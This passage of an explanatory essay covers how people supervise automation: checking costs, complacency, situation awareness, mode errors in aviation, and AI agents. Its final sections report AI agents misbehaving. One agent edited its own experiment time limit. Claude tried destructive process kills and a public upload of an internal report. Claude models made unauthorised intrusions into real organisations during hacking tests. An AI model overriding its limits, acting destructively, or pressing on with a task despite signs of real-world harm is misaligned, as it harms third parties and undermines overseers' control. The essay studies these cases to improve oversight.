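where p is the chance that the output contains an error, q is the chance that the check finds an error if there is one, L is the loss avoided by finding it, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose 1% of overnight runs go wrong, the researcher's check catches half of the bad ones, and each catch saves 40 hours of later repair. The check is then worth at most 0.01 × 0.5 × 40 = 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes. If she spent an hour on it every morning, 100 runs would cost her 100 hours and save her 20 on average.

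The 12-minute limit depends on the inputs. If the hospitals have just changed their file format and p rises to 10%, the same check is worth up to two hours. Comparing record counts before and after the merge takes a minute and is well worth doing, even if it catches only one error in ten. A check with a very low q is worth almost nothing, even when the stakes are high.

The loss may also fall on someone else. If a wrong estimate wastes four hours of its author's time and 36 hours of other laboratories' time, an author who counts only her own loss will spend about one minute on a check that merits 12 minutes when everyone's loss is counted. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models this separation with a worker who chooses how hard to verify and an institution that judges the result. In the model of *Queue & AI* (2026), a backlog also makes each minute of review harder to spare,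 so a reviewer lets through drafts that would be worth checking on a quiet day.

The rule treats a check as a single act, but people also decide how long to keep looking. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, assumes that the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there. Another minute of checking pays as long as the error it may still find is worth more than the minute. The best checking time is therefore

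V* = κ ln(pL/κ),

or zero if p is below κ/L. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes and L is 590 minutes, so checking starts to pay when more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. A reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if 10% are wrong, and less than one minute if 1% are.

A reviewer who follows this policy misses an error in 0.85% of drafts in both cases. As the automation improves, the reviewer spends less time checking, but the share of finished drafts with an error stays the same until the automation's error rate falls below the threshold and checking stops. The exact result depends on the assumed search curve and on each draft having at most one important error.

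The model also estimates the time lost to misplaced trust. Suppose 10% of drafts are wrong but the reviewer believes only 1% are. She saves about 12 minutes of review time per draft but lets errors through in 8.5% of drafts. After accounting for later repairs, she loses 33.5 minutes per draft compared with a reviewer who knows the true rate. Overestimating the error rate tenfold would waste only about seven minutes per draft.

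Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer checking nine figures in each brief. When its instructions understated the error rate by a factor of ten, it checked seven fewer figures and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. People may respond differently, but the experiment shows how a reviewer with a false belief about reliability can miss errors only because it checks less.

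Moray and Inagaki's defence of rare checking therefore works only for someone who knows the error rate, and the main way to learn it is to check. In Lijo's example, a reviewer needs 352 audited drafts in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below the threshold. For a nightly pipeline, that means carefully checking every run for almost a year, and a software update can make the record obsolete. Months without a noticed problem are much weaker evidence, because a merge can drop patients without any visible sign. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) argues that occasional checks remain valuable as agents improve because they keep the user's trust in line with the agent's performance. The simple rule leaves out this benefit, so it sets the limit somewhat too low.

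### Calling a watcher complacent

Merritt and colleagues report broad agreement that complacency occurs when a person monitoring an automated system checks it less often than they should and their performance fails as a result. Many experiments have measured only the failure and inferred the poor monitoring from it. That reasoning is circular, since it would count a person as complacent for missing a fault that even an ideal monitor might have missed.

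To avoid circular reasoning, an experimenter has to record how often people actually check, using their eye movements or the files and displays they open. The experimenter also has to establish how often they should check, because only people who check less often than that are complacent. Working out the proper rate requires knowing the automation's error rate, what participants could have known about it, how often a check reveals an error, and the consequences of missing errors and of checking, including any worse performance on the other tasks.

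By this standard, the 1993 experiment shows a real change in detection but does not show that anyone was wrong to attend elsewhere. People were also steering and managing fuel, and a steady routine may have deserved less of their attention than an erratic one. The commission errors in Skitka's study are harder to excuse. A wrong instruction named the gauge or waypoint concerned, so the student knew where to look and could check it at a glance. However, a mistake had no consequences for the student outside the laboratory.

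### Experienced users of a coding agent

Usage data from Claude Code offer a test of the two readings outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They stopped it in about 9% of turns, or stretches of work by the agent, compared with 5% for new users with around ten sessions.

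Interruptions did not fall with experience, which suggests that experience does more than make people careless. Anthropic concludes that users change their method of oversight, from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting. The rule for checking partly supports this. Approval prompts have a low q if most people click through them, as the testers who rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands did. In that case, an experienced user may lose little protection by turning the prompts off.

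Users could interrupt more often without paying more attention, though. A user who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing one, but a user on automatic approval has to interrupt it. Users also interrupt for different reasons. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, users already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

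The comparison has other weaknesses. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some people may have been slow to change a setting they never wanted. The sample covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been different from the start.

Anthropic's data from other companies' agents are less reassuring. People were involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where errors are presumably more likely and more serious. Anthropic explains the difference by saying that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. That would be an understandable reason to check less, but the remaining checks could still be insufficient.

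A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), found that people with more expertise in the task had the agent do more per prompt and got better results. Each prompt from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time for novices and 28–33% for users at intermediate level or above. This suggests that long unsupervised stretches are not always a sign of neglect. But a model rated users' expertise based partly on what they asked the agent to verify, so good checking may be part of what the study calls expertise. "Verified" success also relied on signs such as passing tests, and an analysis with 1,100 missing patients might well pass its tests.

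Together the two studies make it unlikely that experienced users generally stop supervising. Neither measured how many faults users missed or how much checking the work needed, so some may still be complacent.

### Accountability and a second person

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that holding some airline pilots accountable had no significant effect on performance in simulated flights that gave them opportunities for both omission and commission errors. Accountability should have helped if people check too little because errors have few consequences for them.

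*Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, which covers parallel studies of students and commercial pilots, reports that pilots who felt accountable for how they dealt with the automation verified it more often and made fewer errors. This is a correlation, and conscientious people may both feel accountable and check more. A later experiment with students by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) reduced both kinds of error by holding people accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability can therefore reduce errors, but an organisation cannot count on creating it by telling people they are accountable. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, a bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference, but it was only £0.75, so this was a weak test of financial incentives.

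In another of the studies for NASA, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found no significant difference in omission or commission errors. Across the experiment, the averages were 1.85 omissions and 3.25 commissions, out of six opportunities for each. By comparison, if each member of a pair independently missed 31% of the events that an aid failed to announce, both would miss fewer than 10% of them.

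The co-pilots also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, a competing task of the kind that draws attention away from automation. People may also make less effort when they share responsibility. Skitka cites earlier work in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes as people working alone. Two co-authors who read the same finished table may catch fewer errors than they expect, especially if each assumes the other has opened the log.

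Skitka also found that telling students they must verify the aid's instructions did not significantly reduce errors, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Explaining omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. This suggests that even an explanation, without practice on planted failures, can reduce part of automation bias, although Parasuraman and Manzey's review concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. The explanation had no effect on omission errors. When the aid misses something, nothing on the screen prompts a person to check, as an instruction from the aid can.

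## How supervisors lose track of what the system is doing

A researcher who opens the merge log every morning can still lose track of her pipeline. She may read that 2,900 records came out, that all five hospital files loaded and that the model converged, and not realise that one hospital is missing from the analysis. Situation awareness involves perceiving what a process is doing, understanding it and predicting what it will do next, and she has perceived the facts without understanding them.

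In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Esin Kiris link the loss of situation awareness to three effects of automation. People watch less carefully, they receive information passively instead of working it out, and they get different feedback from the process.

### Watching, working things out and feedback

Supervisors watch a system less when their vigilance lapses or they become complacent. They also look at a process less as automation takes over more of the work, the psychologist Christopher Wickens (2021) reports in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA. Wickens uses a model in which people look at a display more often if it is noticeable, changes often and matters to their task, and less often if it takes effort to reach. A merge log matters to the task, but under this model people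 will look at it less often if it sits in a separate folder and has looked the same for six months.

Wickens describes an experiment in which students steered a simulated NASA robot arm past obstacles using three camera views. Some steered by hand, some followed a guidance line on the screen, and some watched an autopilot follow the line. The students practiced for several hours and completed six trials without a fault. On the seventh, the experimenters entered wrong coordinates, so that the line led into a table, and disabled the warning that the arm was too close to an obstacle. The autopilot gave the best results on the normal trials and the worst on the faulty one. The guidance line alone improved performance on the normal trials and did little harm on the faulty one. Wickens reports that a model of reduced monitoring accurately predicted how much the autopilot worsened performance on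 the faulty trial, which supports the idea that those students had been looking less.

A supervisor can keep watching a system and still not understand what it is doing. People remember material better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it (the generation effect). Wickens applies this finding to automation, arguing that operators who no longer choose actions lose track of the state those actions produced. A researcher who decides by hand which hospital stays are too long to be real has to ask what a 200-day stay would mean and which wards could have one. If a program makes the decision and reports "60 stays excluded", she can read the message without asking either question.

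A person can see every value on a screen and still not know what state the process is in. Each number in the merge log is correct, but its meaning depends on other numbers. To interpret the 2,900, the researcher has to compare it with the 4,000 records that went in, the number of duplicates she expected and the count for each hospital. An automated run continues whether or not she makes these comparisons.

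Automation can also remove or hide the feedback that would have prompted a comparison. In 1985, an engine on a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost thrust, and the autopilot compensated for the uneven pull until it no longer could and the aircraft rolled over. Wickens cites the accident as a failure to monitor engine thrust, but the autopilot also masked the uneven pull, which would have made the problem obvious to a pilot flying by hand. Similarly, if a program fills in missing blood-test results with averages, the researcher never sees the gaps that would have shown her that a laboratory had stopped reporting.

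Randall Mumaw makes the related argument in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) that cockpit displays have left crews with an incomplete understanding of the automation even when it worked as designed. Experiments in nuclear control rooms partly support this. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that showing operators the hidden activity of component-level automation helped them, but a third experiment did not reproduce the benefit for automation that carried out whole procedures.

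### Endsley and Kiris's experiment

To find out which change mattered most, Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task with varying amounts of help from an expert system, a program that uses stored rules to recommend decisions. At one extreme, people made every decision themselves, and at the other, the system made them all. In between, the system made recommendations, acted with the person's consent, or acted unless the person objected. The system then failed, and people had to decide for themselves.

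People with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the automation failed, and how much awareness they lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept. People using the automation could report the basic facts about as well as those working by hand, but they understood less well what the facts meant.

Endsley and Kiris concluded, by elimination, that passive processing was the most likely cause. If people had simply stopped looking, they should have done worse on the basic facts too, and they had no task other than navigation to compete for their attention. The conclusion may not carry over to a researcher who has three other jobs to do while her pipeline runs, since she could easily lose track of both the facts and their meaning.

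### Freezing the simulation

Endsley usually measures awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the displays and asks questions about the situation at that moment. The score is the share of answers that match the simulator's record. In an air traffic experiment that Wickens describes, one question was about the relative altitude of a particular flight.

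In a SAGAT test of the overnight analysis, an experimenter might stop the run after the merge and ask the researcher how many records remain, which hospital lost the most records, and whether the analysis due at noon will be affected. These questions cover perception, understanding and foresight. Because the test takes place during the run, it can reveal a misunderstanding that the researcher would later correct and forget.

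However, SAGAT is partly a memory test because it blanks the screen. An operator may not remember a pressure reading but know which display shows it and when to look. Some researchers therefore count knowing where to find information as part of awareness, and use methods that leave the displays on. This matters for research computing because the logs can still be checked later. Someone who can't recall the record count but always compares it with the input is better placed to catch an error than someone who remembers 2,900 and doesn't question it.

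SAGAT also tests individuals, whereas members of a control-room crew may each hold only part of the knowledge. Experimenters choose the questions, so they can miss an aspect of the situation that turns out to matter. Stopping a realistic exercise with professional crews is disruptive, so some researchers have waited until the end to ask their questions.

Critics have questioned whether situation awareness is a valid concept. De Winter and Eisma cite an older critique of it, along with findings by Bakdash and colleagues that awareness scores correlate poorly with performance. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) accuses them of cherry-picking and treats the older critique as settled by a 2008 rebuttal. A weak correlation would not make awareness scores meaningless, since a person can understand a problem and still respond badly, but experimenters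 couldn't use the scores as a substitute for measuring whether people catch and fix failures.

### Eighteen experiments together

Single experiments had given mixed results, so Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 of them in a 2014 meta-analysis to examine how outcomes changed with the degree of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does. The expected pattern, called the "lumberjack effect" because taller trees fall harder, is that more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails.

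Many of the experiments did not report effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues worked with rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions once by degree of automation and once by outcome, and treated conditions as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to +1.

Suppose an experiment compares low, medium and high automation, and performance after a failure is significantly worse only at the high level. Of the three pairs of conditions, two show worse performance with more automation and one is a tie. With the usual correction for ties, tau is −2/√(3 × 2), or about −0.82. Tau would be the same whether performance fell by 5% or by half.

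| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after a failure | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |
| Workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |

The benefit for routine work is much better established than the costs. The p-values for the costs come from one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double them, to about 0.06 for performance after a failure and 0.10 for awareness, and neither would meet the usual 0.05 standard. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, showed no significant change in four and rose in two, one of them reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and David Kaber. The 1995 navigation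 experiment was among the clearest cases of harm, at −0.84 for both awareness and performance after the failure.

The meta-analysis also counted some errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of lost awareness. People can make those errors for other reasons, including complacency, which makes checking seem unnecessary. The awareness figure therefore reflects people's actions as well as their knowledge.

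Harm appeared most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The second figure is less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and both came from a group that included two of the meta-analysis's authors. The robot-arm experiment showed a similar pattern, in which the guidance line did little harm and the autopilot did a lot. For the overnight analysis, this suggests that a program that flags implausible hospital stays threatens the researcher's understanding less than one that decides which to delete.

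Each increase in automation seemed to bring some benefit and some risk, so a designer has to weigh the two based on how serious a failure would be. The results did not support the popular rule that a medium level of automation is best.

Wickens, a co-author of the meta-analysis, has called the awareness effect weak and noted that the correlation does not prove that lost awareness causes poor recovery. An experiment by Fitri Trapsilawati and colleagues comes closer to testing whether it does. In the experiment, 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After a period of perfect advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would bring an aircraft too close to another. Half the participants also had a display showing the aircraft's altitudes from the side. This group scored higher on SAGAT questions and coped much better with the first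 bad recommendation. But the display also showed the new conflict directly, so it may have helped them spot the bad advice without improving their general awareness.

### Professional crews in a nuclear simulator

Most of the 18 experiments tested students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning found little sign of the predicted drawbacks in the four that did not. They argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from tasks that students learn in a few hours may not apply to a power station.

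The four experiments are weak evidence for that view. One had six participants and another had three in each automation condition, so both could easily have missed real effects. The ranking method records "no significant difference" as a correlation of zero, which looks like evidence of no effect.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment in which eight licensed crews worked in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant. They used computerised procedures with four degrees of automation, from manual to highly automated. During a routine test of the pressure relief system, one valve stuck open. The crew was supposed to close a second valve to block the leak, and to close it again when later disturbances reopened the path.

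More automation did not significantly affect the crews' workload or how well they handled the stuck valve. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. But *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), a presentation of the same research, lists significant effects on operators' ratings of out-of-the-loop problems and of cooperation with the automation. It marks the out-of-the-loop ratings as support for the lumberjack model.

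The presentation also covers an earlier experiment with automated procedures, in which most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators. Routine work became more efficient, but there was no detectable effect on performance during failures, situation awareness or workload. In a third study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. Experts searched the records for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop and found 17 probable cases. After examining them, the experts concluded that the expected drop in performance had not occurred.

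### The 2020 reply

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues object in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020) that the experiment did not create the situation their prediction covers, because the valve failed while the computerised procedures kept working. In a proper test, the procedures would have disappeared or given the crew a wrong step. A working aid might well help operators deal with a broken valve, and a more automated aid might help them more.

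Experiments in which the automation works correctly provide little evidence about how supervisors handle its failures. Suppose a hospital sends a damaged file to a data pipeline. If the program correctly reports the damage, more automation may help the researcher respond. But if the program itself damages the file during the merge and reports success, she has to discover the fault without its help.

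Wickens and colleagues also object to the awareness measure. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. An operator could know from training that a valve's position matters without knowing whether it is open. SAGAT would have tested whether the operator knew its position at the time. The ratings may therefore have reflected general knowledge of the plant more than awareness of its current state.

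The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether gains in normal operation might offset any losses during a failure. Eight crews in each condition may also have been too few to detect effects that could matter a great deal in a nuclear plant. By a standard calculation, a simple comparison of two conditions across eight crews has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the average difference is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' differences.

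Jamieson and Skraaning defended their conclusions in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They added data from two further scenarios and again found no effect on response time or task performance. They calculated that the added data gave the analysis a statistical power of 0.94. This weakens the complaint about sample size, though the analysis could still have missed an effect smaller than the one assumed in the power calculation. More data of the same kind cannot resolve the objection that the aid kept working.

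They also chose their awareness measure because freezing the simulator would have interrupted the crews' work, and they argue that nobody has properly validated any awareness measure for process control. They point out that the meta-analysis itself accepted indirect signs of lost awareness. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it weakens the meta-analysis's awareness result as well as the criticism of their own result.

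Tao (2021), another study from the nuclear industry, found the opposite effect on awareness. It tested emergency procedures and found that a high level of automation gave good performance and a lower mental workload but reduced operators' situation awareness. Since similar studies produced such different results, how researchers define and measure awareness may matter as much as whether they study students or professionals.

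### What counts as automation failure

The argument over the valve led to a wider dispute about what counts as "automation failure". In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that researchers define the term either too narrowly or too broadly. A definition limited to faults in the automation itself excludes many real accidents, while one that includes any unexpected behaviour leaves almost no result that could contradict the theory.

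In one proposed classification of automation failures, an elementary failure occurs when a part of the automation breaks or contains a programming error. A systemic failure arises from how the automation connects with everything around it, as when a faulty sensor feeds it wrong data. A breakdown of interaction occurs when the design misleads its users, for instance by hiding what the system is doing.

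Fifteen commentaries followed. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, observe that operators care mainly about whether the automation does its job, and regard any loss of that support as a failure. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wants the analysis to cover whole systems of people and machines. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, examines the limits of the concept of automation failure as the system's boundaries expand.

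Endsley agreed with Jamieson and Skraaning that the stuck valve represented many real automation failures, but she also agreed with the other criticisms of their experiment. She added that crews who had already seen one stuck valve would hardly be surprised by another, and that asking about awareness at the end might capture what operators had worked out by then instead of what they knew when the fault occurred. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that crews differed widely in whether and when they found the solution, which suggests that the crews had not simply learned to expect the fault.

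Endsley also examined 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents, and judged that 58% involved people being out of the loop or lacking situation awareness. These cases show that professionals do lose track of automated systems, but not that more automation makes the problem more likely, because they leave out flights where highly automated aircraft had no trouble or crews recovered.

Part of the disagreement is about what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning treat it as a general rule, so repeated failures to find it in realistic settings count heavily against it. Endsley argues that more automation makes out-of-the-loop problems more likely, depending on the display, the training and the competing tasks. Her version fits the mixed results better, but it is harder to refute unless she specifies how much the risk should rise and under what conditions.

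Experiments have covered only some of the ways automation fails. One commentary sorted 93 failure events from driving research into the new categories and found only two studies that had used systemic failures. The missing hospital in the overnight analysis is a systemic failure, because no component broke and the merge program compared the patient numbers as its author intended.

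## When automation does something its supervisor did not expect

People supervise machines using a mental model, which is their picture of how the machine works and what it is doing now. The researcher's model was wrong because she had assumed that the merge program would recognise a patient number with or without its leading zero. An automation surprise happens when a system does something its supervisor did not expect and cannot immediately explain.

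Woods and Sarter (1997), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, also count it as a surprise when the automation fails to do something the person expected. They treat surprises as symptoms of a mismatch between people and machines, which suggests that more careful operators would not be enough to prevent surprises. A surprise at least alerts the supervisor, who would keep giving commands based on a false understanding of the automation if they never noticed the mismatch.

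### Losing track of the mode

A mode is an operating state that determines how a machine responds to commands. Caps lock, for example, puts a keyboard in a mode where the letter keys produce capitals. A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is taken while the system is in another, such as typing a password with caps lock accidentally on.

Mode errors become more likely as the number of modes grows, because the user has to know what each one does and how they interact. They also become more likely when modes change without a command, and the only sign of such a change may be a few letters on a display that nobody has a reason to read. An autopilot changes mode by design when it reaches the chosen altitude and levels off. Modes can also change by accident. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) describes a flight in which someone wiping the control panel knocked the autopilot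 out of altitude hold and into a climb, and the crew did not notice at once.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied these problems in airline pilots who used the flight management system, the computer that guides an aircraft along its planned route. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) combined a survey of pilots' experiences with a simulator experiment and an analysis of mode errors. The experiment combined situations that had caused trouble in surveys, incident reports and training into a single simulated flight. The pilots could operate the system in standard situations, but gaps in their understanding appeared in unusual ones, especially when time was short.

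Routine success can hide gaps in a supervisor's understanding for a long time. A researcher who has run a pipeline 200 times on clean files may have no idea what it does when a file arrives half empty.

Sarter and Woods later ran a full simulated flight on the Airbus A320, one of the most automated airliners of its day. Pilots still made mode errors and were surprised by the automation, but they now had more opportunities to intervene too late or not at all. This may be because the A320's automation did more on its own and its parts affected one another more. Pilots therefore had to catch more changes they had not commanded.

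### The Strasbourg accident

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 flew into a mountain while descending towards Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. According to the French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the aircraft started down at the right distance from the airport but descended at about four times the correct rate.

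The pilots set the descent using a knob and display window shared by two autopilot modes. The number displayed was the flight path angle in one mode and the vertical speed, in hundreds of feet per minute, in the other.

| Autopilot mode | Number in the window | Meaning | Resulting descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight path angle | 3.3 | 3.3 degrees | About 800 feet per minute |
| Vertical speed | 33 | 3,300 feet per minute | 3,300 feet per minute |

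The captain had correctly worked out a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while briefing the approach, but the autopilot was almost certainly in vertical speed mode, and the aircraft settled into a descent of 3,300 feet per minute.

The crew had less than a minute to notice. They had changed runways late in their planning. The controller's directions then left them off the approach line, so they had to correct their course while extending the flaps and landing gear. In the last minute, nearly everything they said about the flight path concerned their sideways position.

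The displays gave several weak signs of trouble. The control panel showed the selected number in digits three times the size of the letters that named the mode. The main flight display showed the chosen heading, altitude and speed, but not the chosen rate or angle of descent. It also drew a box around a new mode for ten seconds, but this is little help to someone who has forgotten to change modes and isn't looking for it. The guidance bars were centred, as they would be on a normal approach, because the autopilot was following its command accurately.

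The vertical speed reading turned amber about 40 seconds before the crash. Twelve seconds later the captain noticed the aircraft was flying too fast and extended the airbrakes, apparently without asking why it had sped up. The captain had flown the A320 for 162 hours and the co-pilot for 61, and the investigators thought it possible that neither had ever seen the amber warning. The recordings contain no sign of surprise from either pilot, so the mismatch seems to have lasted until impact.

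The investigators could not establish what caused the wrong descent rate. They judged two explanations "quite probable". In one, the pilots believed they were in angle mode, because they had forgotten to switch modes or had pressed an identical button nearby. In the other, they knew they were in vertical speed mode but entered the briefed number from memory without thinking about its units. Both would be mode errors, because those digits were right for angle mode, but only the first requires a false belief about the mode.

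The investigators considered a third explanation, a fault in the control panel, very improbable but could not rule it out. No recorder had captured what the panel displayed. Eight months after the accident, a faulty panel on another aircraft passed wrong values to the autopilot three times. The investigators put the rate of such faults at about one per million flying hours, and the rate of mode confusions that crews failed to notice for some time at about one per 100,000. These figures are rough because crews report only some of their errors, but they help explain why the investigators favoured a mode error.

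They also could not show that the panel's design had caused the accident. They concluded more cautiously that the displays suited a crew who understood the flight path but could not adequately warn one who misunderstood it. This is a serious weakness in a display meant for supervision, because people who misunderstand the situation need the warning most.

At least two very similar incidents had already happened in different countries, and neither the manufacturers nor the certification authorities knew of them. One airline had banned the angle mode because it did not want to pay for the extra training it considered necessary. So the information needed to foresee the accident existed, but nobody had brought it together.

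### Comparing the machine with the user's beliefs

Designers can also look for mismatches before an accident happens. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a method of checking whether a display and a manual tell users enough to predict how a machine will respond. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, showed how to automate a related search. Both approaches describe the machine and the user's beliefs about it as sets of states with rules for moving between them, then run the two descriptions side by side.

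Suppose a program for the hospital study has three states: stopped, reading the hospitals' current files, and reading saved copies from last week. If a hospital's server stops responding, the program switches to the saved copies on its own and keeps reading them until someone restarts it. The screen shows "Running" whichever files the program is reading. The researcher doesn't know about the saved copies, so her mental model has only two states, stopped and running on current files.

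| Event | Program's actual state | State the researcher believes it is in |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Stopped | Stopped |
| She presses "Start" | Reading current files | Running on current files |
| A hospital's server fails | Reading saved copies | Running on current files |
| The hospital corrects a record and she presses "Refresh" | Reading saved copies, without the correction | Running on current files, with the correction |

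The mismatch begins when the server fails. It leads to a mode error one step later, when she presses a button that would load the correction in one state but reloads old data in the other.

A user's model needs to separate two of the machine's states only when the difference between them matters to the task. If the program switched between two identical servers, the researcher could treat both states as "running", because every button would have the same effect on her results. The switch to saved copies does matter, so the designer could display "Running on saved copies", or remove this third state by making the program stop when a server fails.

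For a real system, a model checker does the search. This program explores every state the system can reach and reports any sequence of events that makes the two descriptions diverge. Rushby used one to reproduce a known surprise in the MD-88 airliner's autopilot, in which a pilot's adjustment while the aircraft was levelling off could cancel the levelling-off.

The search's results depend on the accuracy of the assumed mental model. Designers can base this model on the training manual or on interviews with experts, but real users forget things and differ from one another. The Strasbourg pilots had been trained on an aircraft with both descent modes, so a model based on their training would have contained both. An analyst would have found the probable error only by including forgetting to switch modes as a possible event. The number of states also grows quickly with the number of settings.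 A system with 20 independent on-off settings has more than a million combinations.

### Agents that take an unexpected route

AI agents can surprise their supervisors without any change of mode. In 2024, Sakana AI tested its AI Scientist, an agent that generates research ideas, runs experiments and writes up the results. Users could limit how long an experiment ran. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) recounts that when experiments went over the limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Anyone who thought the limit was fixed had the wrong mental model, because it was part of the code the agent was working on.

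Anthropic reported an internal case in August 2026. During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of programs running on a computing cluster). It also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran.

Anthropic's article doesn't explain what the user had asked for or why the agent chose those commands, so outsiders can't tell which expectation was wrong. The mismatch is easier to see in another case from the article, in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The user presumably wanted the report to stay inside the company, but Claude's fallback served only the goal of uploading it. The check blocked this action too. Anthropic chose these examples to promote the check, so they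 don't show how often agents do such things.

### Simulations connected to the real internet

In other incidents, the staff were wrong about the agent's environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations while being tested on their hacking abilities. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

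An outside partner had built all the tests, and a configuration error had left them connected to the real internet. Staff thought of the tests as simulations with no internet access, and the models' instructions described them the same way. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of work with no human messages between the models' actions, so no person was taking part who might have questioned the instructions.

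Staff discovered the difference by searching old records. They first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which they thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. Their understanding of which tests were connected was also incomplete, so this search missed a set of transcripts from tests that had internet access. In August, while gathering records for METR, an outside research organisation, staff found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

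Anthropic also revised its first explanation of the models' behaviour. In July, it said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. The main evidence was that the models kept calling the internet simulated in their written reasoning. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based solely on what it had written.

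By then it had tested the explanation on the most serious incident, in which a model published malicious software on a public site. Researchers showed separate copies of the same model each output from the run, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly identified such signs at only about 1% of its actions. When researchers edited the record to make the real connection more obvious, the model's reasoning acknowledged it more often, but its actions hardly changed. Stating unambiguously that the connection was real did stop the model from using its original route.

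Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. The edited-record experiments support this conclusion better than the written reasoning alone, because they tested what the model did. But other AI models graded most of the results, and the staff could not check every grade by hand. The bias also doesn't explain all the incidents. One model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise, and another stopped once it recognised that the systems were real.

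The UK AI Security Institute reported a further incident in August, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes from the July ones. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and it then took actions they had not authorised. Because they already knew the model was connected, checking the configuration would not have revealed the problem.

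### Why a mode display is not enough for an agent

The classic remedy for mode errors is to show the current mode more clearly. On the A320, for example, designers could display "3,300" instead of "33", so that pilots would not mistake a speed for an angle. This works because an autopilot has a fixed list of modes, which designers can label and pilots can learn.

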